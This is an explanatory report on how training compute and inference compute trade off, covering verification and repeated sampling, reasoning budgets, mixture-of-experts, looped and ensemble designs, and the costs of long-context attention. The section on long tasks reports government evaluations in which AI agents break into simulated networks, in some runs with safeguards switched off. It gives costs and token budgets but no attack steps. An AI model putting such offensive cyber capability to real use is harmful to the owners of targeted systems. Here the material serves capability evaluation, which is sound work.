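This comes to 83 per cent for the model with a 20 per cent success rate and 29 per cent for the one with a 2 per cent rate, where wrong answers that pass the check outnumber right ones by more than two to one. Further attempts do not raise either figure, so the weaker model never catches up, whereas with a perfect check it did so after 100 attempts.

Without a way to check the answers, picking one at random leaves the success rate at p. Voting among the answers helps when the right answer is the most common one. If a particular wrong answer is more common, sampling more answers makes the vote more likely to pick it.

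AlphaCode, a system that DeepMind built in 2022 for programming contests, shows how much the benefit of extra samples depends on identifying the correct ones. Villalobos and Atkinson fitted curves to its published results for different model sizes and numbers of samples. When a single correct sample counted as success, the fit implied that 1,000 to 10,000 times as much inference compute could replace up to a hundredfold difference in training compute at low success rates. Close to perfect accuracy, a millionfold increase could replace a 10,000-fold difference. When the system had to filter its samples down to ten and one of those had to be correct, inference compute could replace only about a tenfold difference in training compute, which required a 28-fold increase. Beyond that, extra samples no longer helped because the filter did not reliably keep the correct ones.

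With a poor judge, extra samples can even increase the error. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied a simple statistical model that draws k predictions and favours those that a judge scores highly. With an accurate judge, the error keeps falling as k grows, in the ideal case as 1/k². If the judge gives its highest scores to answers far enough from the right one, the error falls at first and then rises, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that the judge overrates. Halder and Pehlevan found a similar turning point when one small language model, Mistral-7B, judged the answers of another, Llama-3-8B, to school mathematics problems.

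In the theoretical model, more samples reduce the error faster than more training data when the judge is good and the task is fairly easy. This advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. The experiments with language models support the theory only broadly, but the conclusion fits the AlphaCode results.

### Exchange rates by type of task

Villalobos and Atkinson's survey was the first systematic attempt to quantify the tradeoff between training and inference compute. For each technique with enough data, they fitted performance as a function of both, then drew curves of equal performance, like the curve of equal loss in the previous section. They measured how far they could move along each curve before the marginal rate became worse than six to one, and used the results to estimate how much training compute a developer could save on three types of task.

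| Type of task | Saving in training compute | Increase in compute per task |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that need no specific facts or very narrow skills | about 10-fold | 10- to 100-fold |
| Tasks with step-by-step reasoning, or that split into easier parts | about 100-fold | 100- to 1,000-fold |
| Tasks with a cheap check and room for many parallel attempts | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold |

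The last row rests on weak evidence, and Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in it. They had seen such large exchanges only in programming and formal proofs, and the AlphaCode fit extends over twice the range of the data behind it. The accuracy of Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, levelled off after a certain number of samples, even when one correct sample was enough to count as success. If AlphaCode's accuracy also levels off beyond the measured range, the fit is wrong. Even if the row is right, few users could afford the extra computation, because a millionfold increase would raise the cost of a one-cent task to $10,000.

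Combining techniques can increase the savings, but usually by less than the sum of what each saves alone. In Hex, adjusting both the amount of search and the balance between network size and training gave nearly the sum of the two separate savings. Villalobos and Atkinson expect less in other domains, because techniques that work in the same way interfere with each other. Tree search and repeated sampling, for example, both run the model many times on one problem. For tasks whose answers can't be checked easily, they expect combinations to save at most two to three orders of magnitude.

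### Longer reasoning

Villalobos and Atkinson could not fit a curve for reasoning. In 2023 a user could ask a model to work through a problem step by step, but could not control how long it did so. That changed in late 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning model. Reasoning models generate reasoning tokens before their answer, which they can use to build on earlier results, correct mistakes or try a different approach. Many models now have an effort setting that controls how much they reason.

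Ruiloba Portilla used this newer data to test the exchange rate. The analysis takes public results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, groups them by estimated training compute and number of tokens generated, and averages the ten best scores in each group. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models with about 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute reached 70 per cent with 111,300 tokens, while models with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Both token counts are totals for a whole run of the test.

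The difference between 111,300 and 1.6 million is a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla puts it at 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. The corrected figure still falls within Villalobos and Atkinson's range for most language tasks. It is also close to the factor of 15 that Jones found in Hex, though nothing suggests this is more than a coincidence.

A smaller model uses less computation per token, so using 14 times as many tokens takes less than 14 times as many FLOP. If both groups had the same number of training tokens per parameter, the models with less training would have about 3.2 times fewer parameters and would need only about 4.5 times as much computation to reach the score. The real figure depends on the models' sizes, which many developers keep secret.

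A more serious problem is that the groups contain different models from different years. Ruiloba Portilla finds that newer models score higher with the same number of tokens, so part of the gap between the groups may come from release date rather than training compute. The curves also do not follow a single model as it gets more tokens, because the ten best models at a large budget may differ from the ten best at a small one. Training compute for most closed models is estimated, with errors large enough to affect the ratio. The comparison is therefore compatible with the older estimates but does little to narrow them.

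OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, released on the same day, allow a fairer comparison. The larger model was trained with nine times as much compute. Both are mixtures of experts, with 3.6 and 5.1 billion active parameters, so the larger model uses only about 1.4 times as much compute per token. It scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more.

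Longer reasoning narrowed the gap between the two models on one benchmark and widened it on another. The larger model tended to gain more on the harder tests, perhaps because the smaller one could not solve many of the hard problems however long it reasoned. Each slope is based on only two effort settings, so the exact ratios mean little.

### Long tasks need large budgets

Most of Ruiloba Portilla's data come from tests with short questions, and they leave out repeated sampling. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied agents that work on one task for much longer. When the text grows too long for the model, the software replaces the older part with a summary so the agent can continue.

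In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on hacking exercises by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8 per cent of the tasks, agents succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, an average run cost around $10 and no run cost more than $60, which an attacker or a company with one valuable task could easily afford.

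Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens that any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. It covers 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents. Tokens rose with human time to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. The post also gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. These figures imply about a thousandfold rise from a minute to an hour, while the exponent implies at most about a sixtyfold rise, so the direction of the relationship is more certain than its size.

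A tight token budget therefore makes a model look worse, especially on long tasks. AISI estimates the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human. Raising the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, increased that length about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours.

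Better models can make the large token budget unnecessary. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two models well above the previous trend, solved the longest tasks in the set nearly every time within 2.5 million tokens.

Weaker models cannot always catch up by using more tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, including The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 100 million, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plateaued at a low level, while the newer Mythos Preview completed most of the steps. Across the benchmarks, newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and did not consistently use fewer tokens.

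A harder test in December 2026 gave a similar result. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, using a median of 73.1 million tokens at a cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders took part. These comparisons between generations do not isolate the effect of training compute, since newer models also benefit from better data and methods. But they show that success often requires both a capable model and a large token budget.

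### Where the exchange stops

Ruiloba Portilla found that scores on every benchmark examined levelled off or fell beyond a certain number of tokens, for models from every half-year period. The most useful token budget has generally grown over time. The remaining gain from more tokens depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues raised token limits well above the usual ones and averaged the results across models. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Going from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering.

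One reason for the plateaus is that models stop producing new answers. McFadyen and colleagues let each model submit any number of answers, and stopped a run when three answers in a row were essentially the same. Without feedback, more than 90 per cent of runs on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro ended this way, with much of the token budget unused.

Starting afresh can be worth more than extending a run. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up a program. It compared their progress with that of repeated independent attempts. If one contestant makes n independent attempts and another makes m, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first contestant wins with probability n/(n + m). On the Elo scale, every tenfold increase in attempts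 is therefore worth 400 points.

Several agents gained faster than that at first, since they could build on their earlier work. At the largest budgets, all four gained more slowly. On one packing problem, three separate runs that shared 100 million tokens beat a single long run by 264 points. They beat ten short runs by 355 points because those runs were too short to make much progress. The strongest human contestants on similar problems kept improving for days and overtook the agents.

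Missing knowledge also limits what extra attempts can achieve. If a model has never learned a fact and cannot work it out, p is close to zero, and pass@k stays close to zero for any practical number of attempts. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore exclude tasks that depend on specific facts from their estimate for most language tasks. Multiple-choice tests can hide this limit, because a model that guesses at random among four options has a pass@10 of 94 per cent. A search engine can supply a missing fact, but this adds information as well as computation.

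A model gains less from repeated attempts when it can't check its answers, even if it is capable of a good one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right. Without that feedback the gain was 9 points, even with a run counted as successful if any of its answers was right.

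On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, much can depend on choosing the best of several answers. Raising the token limit from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the same budget into ten separate runs, at least one run scored above the median 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for one long run. The models could produce better answers, but identifying them required the benchmark's grader, which used criteria written by doctors. When the models kept working without feedback, they often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

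## Which designs save parameters, data or computation in training but cost more to run?

A developer can also build the trade-off between training and inference into the model's design. A mixture of experts reaches a given quality with less training compute, but the operator has to hold all its parameters in memory. A looped model has fewer parameters but passes each token through some of them several times. An ensemble learns more from a small amount of text, but the operator has to run every model in it. Only the mixture of experts clearly saves training compute, and the other two usually take more compute in both training and inference.

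### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary language model, each layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and holds most of the layer's parameters. A mixture of experts replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. A model that uses all its parameters for every token is called dense.

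DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a router gives each of 256 experts a score between 0 and 1 by comparing the token's vector with a vector for that expert. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. One further expert processes every token. If the router kept choosing the same few experts, the rest would learn little and the chips running them would sit idle. To prevent this, after each training step the software makes overloaded experts slightly less likely to be chosen and underused ones slightly more likely.

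About 98 per cent of the model's parameters are in the experts. The sizes listed in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) work out at 44 million parameters per expert, or 11.3 billion for the 257 experts in a layer, and 58 of the 61 layers have experts. Each token uses nine experts in each of those layers, or 23 billion parameters. Attention and the other parts bring the total used per token to about 37 billion.

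DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the 6ND formula takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would take 18 times as much on the same text, but it would also be better, so the fair comparison is with a dense model of equal quality. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts V3's training compute at 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 394 billion for a dense Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 2,448 billion for a dense Llama model with 405 billion. The paper describes mixtures of experts as comparable to dense models or better. The saving in compute per token is about tenfold if the Llama model is the one of equal quality, but only 1.6-fold if the Qwen model is.

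Training time on chips shows a similar difference. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) compares DeepSeek-V3's 2.79 million hours on NVIDIA's H800 chips with about 30.84 million hours on the more powerful H100 for Llama 3.1 405B. But Josephson also credits a more compact form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic, so the elevenfold gap overstates what the mixture-of-experts design alone saved.

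Experiments that isolate the effect also find a large saving. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) measured the compute advantage of mixtures of experts over dense models. The advantage grew as a power law as each token used a smaller share of the experts. It also grew with the compute budget, and reached sixfold or more in some configurations. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted a loss formula with an extra term for sparsity, which is higher when each token uses a smaller part of the model. At all five compute budgets, sparser designs reached a lower loss, and the best design had more total parameters but fewer active ones. A developer who follows this result saves compute but gets a model that needs more memory.

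### Why memory limits the size of model that an operator can serve

A mixture of experts also saves compute at inference, but it needs more memory. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, while a dense 405-billion-parameter model uses 8.1 × 10¹¹. At 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, compared with 405 for that dense model and 72 for a dense 72-billion-parameter model. A server with eight H800 chips has only 640 gigabytes of fast memory, so DeepSeek-V3 does not fit, even without a KV cache.

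The operator cannot leave out the idle experts, because the next token may need them. If tokens chose their experts at random, the average number of different experts in use per layer for a batch of B tokens would be

256 × (1 − (1 − 8/256)ᴮ)

At each decoding step, the chips read 8 experts for one user, 163 for 32 users and 245 for 100. With 100 users they read almost the whole model, yet each expert processes only about three tokens. An operator needs about 1,000 simultaneous requests for each expert to receive 32 tokens per step, while a dense model needs only 32 requests to make the same use of each weight it reads. A mixture of experts is therefore cheap to run for an operator with heavy traffic but poorly suited to one with a few dozen users.

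Serving a single user is a special case, because the server needs to read only 37 billion parameters for each token. Zhao and colleagues report that a server costing about $10,000, with one consumer graphics chip, can run the complete model at almost 20 tokens per second. That speed is enough for one person but not for a busy service. The chip cannot hold the whole model, so the server has to keep most of the experts in its slower ordinary memory.

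A busy service spreads the experts over many chips, and the links between chips then limit its speed. In each layer, the chip that handled a token's attention step sends the token's vector to the chips that hold its nine experts, and they send their results back. Zhao and colleagues work through a case where each chip holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. The vector has about 7,000 numbers, at one byte each on the way out and two on the way back:

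time = 32 × 9 × 7,000 × 3 bytes / link speed

This takes 121 microseconds over a network connection of 50 gigabytes per second. The operator splits the requests into two groups, so that one group computes while the other communicates, and each layer therefore takes two of these periods. The 61 layers together take 14.8 milliseconds per token, which limits each user to 67 tokens per second. NVIDIA's GB200 rack links 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second, which would raise the limit to about 1,200 tokens per second. Both limits are theoretical, and Zhao and colleagues had not tested the second.

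Fast links reach only the chips in one group, such as an eight-chip server or a 72-chip rack. If a model is too large for one group, its operator can either spread each layer's experts over several groups and accept slower connections, or give each group a different set of layers, so that every token passes through the groups in turn. If the weights fill half of the 288 gigabytes on each Rubin chip, reading them takes at least 6.5 milliseconds, so one group can produce at most about 150 tokens per second for each user. A model whose layers are divided among four groups can produce at most 38. Total output falls much less than each user's speed, because the groups can work on different requests at the same time.

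The largest model that an operator can serve at a good speed is therefore roughly

parameters = groups in sequence × memory per group × share for weights / bytes per parameter

A GB200 rack has about 14 terabytes of fast memory. If half of it holds weights at 4 bits each, the rack can hold about 14 trillion parameters. An eight-chip H800 server can hold 640 billion under the same assumptions. Zhao and colleagues estimate that models' memory needs grow by more than 1,000 per cent a year, while the capacity of fast memory grows by less than 50 per cent. Linking more chips into one group is the main way to close this gap.

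Recent models rely on these larger groups. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, choosing 16 experts out of 896 (Kimi, 2026). At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. That is more than the 1.1 terabytes of memory on a server with eight H200 chips, but only a tenth of the memory in a GB200 rack. The model card recommends running K3 on 64 or more closely linked chips, because inference is more efficient when more chips share fast connections. Moonshot also reports that K3 turns compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2, though that figure reflects better data and training methods as well as the sparser design.

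### Looped models

A looped model reuses its layers. It has an opening part P that turns the text s into vectors e, a middle block R that runs r times, and a closing part C that predicts the next token:

e = P(s)

hₜ₊₁ = R(hₜ, e), for t = 0 to r − 1

prediction = C(hᵣ)

Here h is the model's working state, which the block updates on each pass. The block has the same parameters every time, but each pass takes as much arithmetic as a fresh set of layers would. If the model has N₁ parameters that it uses once and N₂ that it loops, then

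inference ≈ 2(N₁ + rN₂) FLOP per token

training ≈ 6(N₁ + rN₂)D FLOP

Looping a model's layers reduces the memory needed for weights but multiplies compute in both training and inference. It would save training compute only if the repeated passes improved the model more than spending the same compute on a larger ordinary model or on more text.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, tested this directly. They trained 116 models on educational web text, with budgets from 4.6 × 10¹⁷ to 2.15 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Every model passed each token through 20 layers. The ordinary models had 20 different layers, while the looped ones had two opening layers, two closing layers and a block of eight, four or two layers that ran two, four or eight times. Compute per token was thus nearly the same for models of equal width. They then fitted the loss with

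L = E + A/(N₁ + r^φ × N₂)ᵃ + B/Dᵇ

The exponent φ measures the value of a repeated pass. If φ were 1, running a block r times would be as good as having r different blocks, and if it were 0, the repeats would add nothing. The fitted value is 0.46, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.41 to 0.53. A block that runs four times is therefore worth about 1.9 different blocks (4 to the power 0.46) but takes the compute of four. For example, a looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes performs like an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion. It has 29 per cent fewer parameters than the ordinary model it matches and uses about 1.7 times the compute per token.

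At equal training compute, the looped models did worse at every budget. Their loss was 0.03 to 0.06 higher with two passes and 0.09 to 0.12 higher with eight. In another pair of models, trained with about 20 times the largest of these budgets, the gap at four passes was 0.061. This was within the range of the smaller runs, so the disadvantage did not shrink with scale.

Better designs can raise φ. Schwethelm and colleagues raised it to 0.65 by carrying two parallel copies of the working state between passes and letting the model mix them. With two passes, this version matched or beat the ordinary model at some budgets, although the ordinary model was not given the same improvement. A common shortcut, running the backward pass through only the later loops, lowered φ to 0.38. It saves about 30 per cent of training compute per token, and the loss at a fixed budget fell because the saved compute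 was used to train on more text. But the best model for each budget became wider, which makes it more expensive to run.

In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion by fixing the number of parameters, at 140 million or 370 million, and varying how they divided a compute budget between loops and text. The best number of loops grew as compute to the power 0.40 and the best amount of text as compute to the power 0.78. With ten times the budget, the best split therefore uses about 2.5 times as many loops and 6 times as much text. The exponents add up to more than 1 because the model repeats only the middle third of its layers, so doubling the loops less than doubles the compute.

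Looping improved scores only at the larger compute budgets. On Core, a collection of language benchmarks, the 140-million-parameter model with the best number of loops scored 7.6 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with 7.9 for the same design trained without loops on more text. At 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the looped model scored 16.2 and the one without loops 15.0. By then the small model had seen so much text that more of it helped little, and loops were a better use of the compute. The comparison leaves out training a larger model, which Schwethelm and colleagues found to be better. Looping therefore makes sense when memory fixes the number of parameters, as on a phone, but adding parameters is better when the developer can choose the model's size.

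Parcae's best-known result also shows a saving in parameters but not compute. A looped model with 770 million parameters scored 25.1 on Core, nearly the same as an ordinary model with 1.3 billion (25.4) and well above an ordinary one of its own size (22.4). But running the middle third of the model eight times takes about 3.3 times the computation of a single pass, so the looped model needs about twice as much inference compute per token as the 1.3-billion-parameter model. It also needs nearly one and a half times as much training compute per token, even though Prairie and colleagues ran the backward pass through only half the loops.

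Looping can also make training unstable. The looped block multiplies its working state by a learned factor on each pass, and if that factor is above 1, the state grows until training fails. Parcae keeps the factor below 1. It trained successfully at all five learning rates tested, while the basic looped design did so at only one.

An operator cannot make up for less training just by adding loops when running the model. Prairie and colleagues found that the loss falls as the number of loops rises, but levels off near the average number used in training.

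The largest experiment gave mixed results. In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter programming models on 18 trillion tokens each. Two loops raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, from 43.0 to 64.4 per cent, but three loops lowered it to 27.6. The two-loop model had the same number of parameters and the same training text as the model without loops, but the second loop roughly doubled the training compute. The drop at three loops may be specific to this design, which saves time by running the loops in parallel. This requires giving each token the previous loop's state of the token before it. Yang and colleagues found that this mismatch does about the same harm at every loop, while the benefit of adding a loop shrinks after the second.

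Saving memory on weights may not help a large service much. In a comparison by Schwethelm and colleagues, a 20-layer model took up 2.55 gigabytes, and a looped version with eight passes and the same compute per token took up 0.98. This let an 80-gigabyte chip hold only 108 conversations of 4,000 tokens instead of 105, because caches filled most of the memory. When they kept all the parameters and ran the looped block eight times, compute per token rose 6.4-fold and the chip could hold only 16 conversations, since each pass needs its own cache.

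### Ensembles

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, expected training text to become scarce because each year web text grows by about 3 per cent while training compute grows fourfold. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens and looked for the lowest loss they could reach with any amount of compute.

The usual remedies, repeating the text and enlarging the model, soon stopped working because the models memorised their training data. The best loss with standard settings was about 3.75. Raising weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, to as much as 30 times its usual strength fixed the memorisation problem. The loss then kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

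Ensembles did better still. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data, and averaged the logarithms of their predicted probabilities. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the 3.43 limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that each separately trained model learns a different subset of the useful patterns in the text.

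To express the gain as data, they calculated how much text the standard method would need to reach the same loss. Their best single model, with 1.4 billion parameters, did as well as the standard method would with 2.09 times as much text, and an ensemble of five such models did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much. More than half of the measured improvement in loss may therefore come from better settings rather than from the ensemble, although the ensemble's share is substantial. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. Tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens showed similar gains, but developers of large models train on about 10,000 times as much.

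Ensembling doesn't reduce the compute needed for training or serving. Training five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, with 16 passes over 200 million tokens of text per model, takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as training a compute-optimal model on the same text. The operator then has to run all five models to produce each token, which takes five times the compute and weight memory of running one.

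Distillation can remove most of this extra inference compute by training a model that takes less compute to run to imitate one that takes more. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, compared with 3.36 for the distilled model and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size. The distilled model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's gain with an eighth of its inference compute, but producing it took still more training compute.

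Ensembles can also help when a developer has little text for a specialised subject. Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, further training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, compared with 35.8 per cent for one of them alone and 39.2 per cent for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. The model trained on the full text used settings from an earlier study, which Kim and colleagues had improved on for their own models, so part of the ensemble's lead over it again comes from the settings.

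| Design | Resource saved | Serving cost added | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Training compute: 1.6- to 10-fold per token for DeepSeek-V3, depending on the dense model it is compared with | Memory for all parameters (671 GB at 8 bits, against 72 to 405 GB) and fast links between chips; compute per token falls | Strong for the direction, from large models in use and controlled tests; the size of the saving is uncertain (Zhao and colleagues; *Towards Greater Leverage*) |
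| Looped model | Parameters: 29 per cent fewer with four passes | About 1.7 times the compute per token, and as much again in training | 116 small runs and one larger pair (Schwethelm and colleagues); gains at a fixed parameter count (Prairie and colleagues) |
| Ensemble | Data: five models match 3.75 times the text under standard training, against 2.09 times for one model | Five times the compute and weight memory; little or none after distillation | Tests on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens (Kim and colleagues) |

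## Why does a long input cost so much to process?

A long input is expensive to process for two reasons. The model compares each token with every token before it, so the arithmetic grows with the square of the input's length. The server must also keep data about every token in fast memory and read it again for each token of the answer. Developers have greatly reduced both the arithmetic and the memory use since 2019, mainly by changing how attention works, but long inputs still cost more per token than short ones.

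### Comparing each token with all the earlier ones

In every layer, the model multiplies a token's vector by three tables of parameters to get a query, a key and a value. To process the newest token, it multiplies that token's query by the key of each token so far, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This gives one score per token. It then converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and adds up the tokens' values in those proportions:

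shareᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √h) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √h)

output = Σᵢ shareᵢ × vᵢ

Here q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and h is the number of entries in the query. A layer does this in many separate heads in parallel, each with its own queries. One head might link a pronoun to a name while another links a closing bracket to the opening one.

The queries of all the heads together usually have d entries, where d is the model's width. Scoring one earlier token therefore takes d multiplications and d additions, so scoring n tokens takes 2dn FLOP. Weighting and adding up the values takes another 2dn FLOP, so attention takes about 4dn FLOP per layer for each new token.

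A layer of a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, has about 12d² parameters. Four tables of d² each produce the queries, keys, values and final output of attention, and the feed-forward network has 8d². At two FLOP per parameter, they take 24d² FLOP per token. Attention costs as much as the parameters when

4nd = 24d², or n = 6d

For a width of 8,192, that is about 49,000 tokens. The exact point depends on the feed-forward network. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, assumes a larger network with three tables instead of two and gets 8d, or about 65,000 tokens.

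In an input of n tokens, the average token has n/2 tokens before it, so the total for attention is about 2n²d FLOP per layer. Doubling the input's length doubles the FLOP for the parameters but quadruples the FLOP for attention. The two totals are equal when n is 12d, the figure from Kaplan and colleagues in the first section.

### The memory that each token takes up

The size of the KV cache, which holds these keys and values, is

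cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × entries per head × bytes per entry × tokens

The factor of 2 accounts for one key and one value. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) works this out for Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 entries per head. At 2 bytes per entry, each token takes 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes. The table applies the formulas to this model, whose width is 8,192.

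| Input tokens | FLOP with the parameters | FLOP for attention | KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 3.3 GB |
| 100,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 33 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 328 GB |

Lengthening an input from 100,000 tokens to a million raises the total arithmetic about 54-fold. The cache grows only tenfold, but at a million tokens it is more than twice the size of the model's parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes.

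A large cache reduces the number of users a server can handle at once. Suppose an operator runs this model on eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, which together have 1,536 gigabytes of fast memory and can read 64 terabytes per second. After loading the parameters, the server has room for 532 requests of 8,000 tokens, 42 requests of 100,000 or 4 requests of a million. In all three cases the memory is nearly full, and reading it once takes about 23 or 24 milliseconds, which is the minimum time for one decoding step. Each user therefore gets a little over 40 tokens per second at all three lengths, but the server's total output falls from about 22,000 tokens per second to 1,800 and then to 180. The chips cost the same to run in each case, so each token of the answer costs about 12 times as much with 100,000 tokens of context as with 8,000, and about 125 times as much with a million.

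Long inputs also reduce the gain from batching, and they do so at shorter lengths when more requests are batched together. Singh calculates that for a single request to Llama 3 70B, reading the cache takes longer than reading the parameters only beyond 427,000 tokens. This threshold falls to 13,400 tokens with 32 requests and to 3,300 with 128. At very long contexts, decoding performs about 8 operations per byte read, regardless of the number of requests, while a B200 needs 281 to keep its arithmetic units busy.

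### Sharing keys and values between heads

The simplest way to shrink the cache is to have several heads share keys and values. Originally, every head had its own. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) proposed multi-query attention, in which each head has its own queries but all heads in a layer share one set of keys and values.

Shazeer tested this on a small translation model with eight heads. He widened the feed-forward network in the version with shared keys and values so that both versions had 211 million parameters. Sharing cut the time for a training step only from 433 milliseconds to 425, but it cut the time for a decoding step for 1,024 sentences from 47 milliseconds to 3.9. Translation quality fell slightly, from 26.7 to 26.5 on the usual scale.

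Sharing keys and values barely affects training, because the chip processes all the tokens of a text together and uses each key and value it loads for many of them. During decoding, it uses each for only one token. Josephson likewise estimates that multi-query attention saves essentially no training compute. A developer who looked only at training costs would have little reason to adopt it, even though it saves a great deal when serving the model.

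However, sharing a single set can hurt quality. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) found that some multi-query models trained unstably and failed when fine-tuned on long inputs. They proposed grouped-query attention as a compromise, with each group of heads sharing one set. They converted an existing Google model, T5 XXL, by averaging the parameters that produce the keys and values within each group, then trained it for another 5 per cent of its original steps.

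| T5 XXL with | Time per example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for every head | 1.51 s | 47.2 |
| Eight shared sets | 0.28 s | 47.1 |
| One shared set | 0.24 s | 46.6 |

Eight sets of keys and values gave nearly all of the speed and lost almost no quality, at least on summarisation, translation and factual questions with inputs of at most 2,048 tokens. Llama 3 70B also uses eight sets for its 64 heads. If each head had its own keys and values, the model's cache would be eight times larger, or 262 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens.

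The saving in memory also allows larger batches. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* calculates the effect for Llama 2 13B, with 8,192 tokens per request, on eight Google chips that have 128 gibibytes of memory in total. With separate keys and values, a batch of 8 requests fits but one of 16 does not, and the server can produce at most 659 tokens per second. With a cache a fifth of the size, a batch of 64 fits and the maximum rises to 3,757 tokens per second.

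Grouped-query attention does not reduce the arithmetic that attention requires. Every head still compares its own query with every earlier token, so each token still takes 4nd operations per layer, and the total grows quadratically with the length of the input.

### Compressing the cache

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one short vector per token in each layer instead of full keys and values. The model learns one table that compresses the token's vector and others that recover each head's keys and values from the compressed version. DeepSeek-V2 stores 576 entries per layer, or 69,120 bytes per token over its 60 layers. That is roughly a fifth of what Llama 3 70B stores, even though DeepSeek-V2 has 128 heads. Decoding takes more arithmetic with this method, because each head works with the shared 576-entry vector, which is longer than an ordinary head's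 key. But decoding usually leaves arithmetic units idle, so the memory savings are worth the extra arithmetic.

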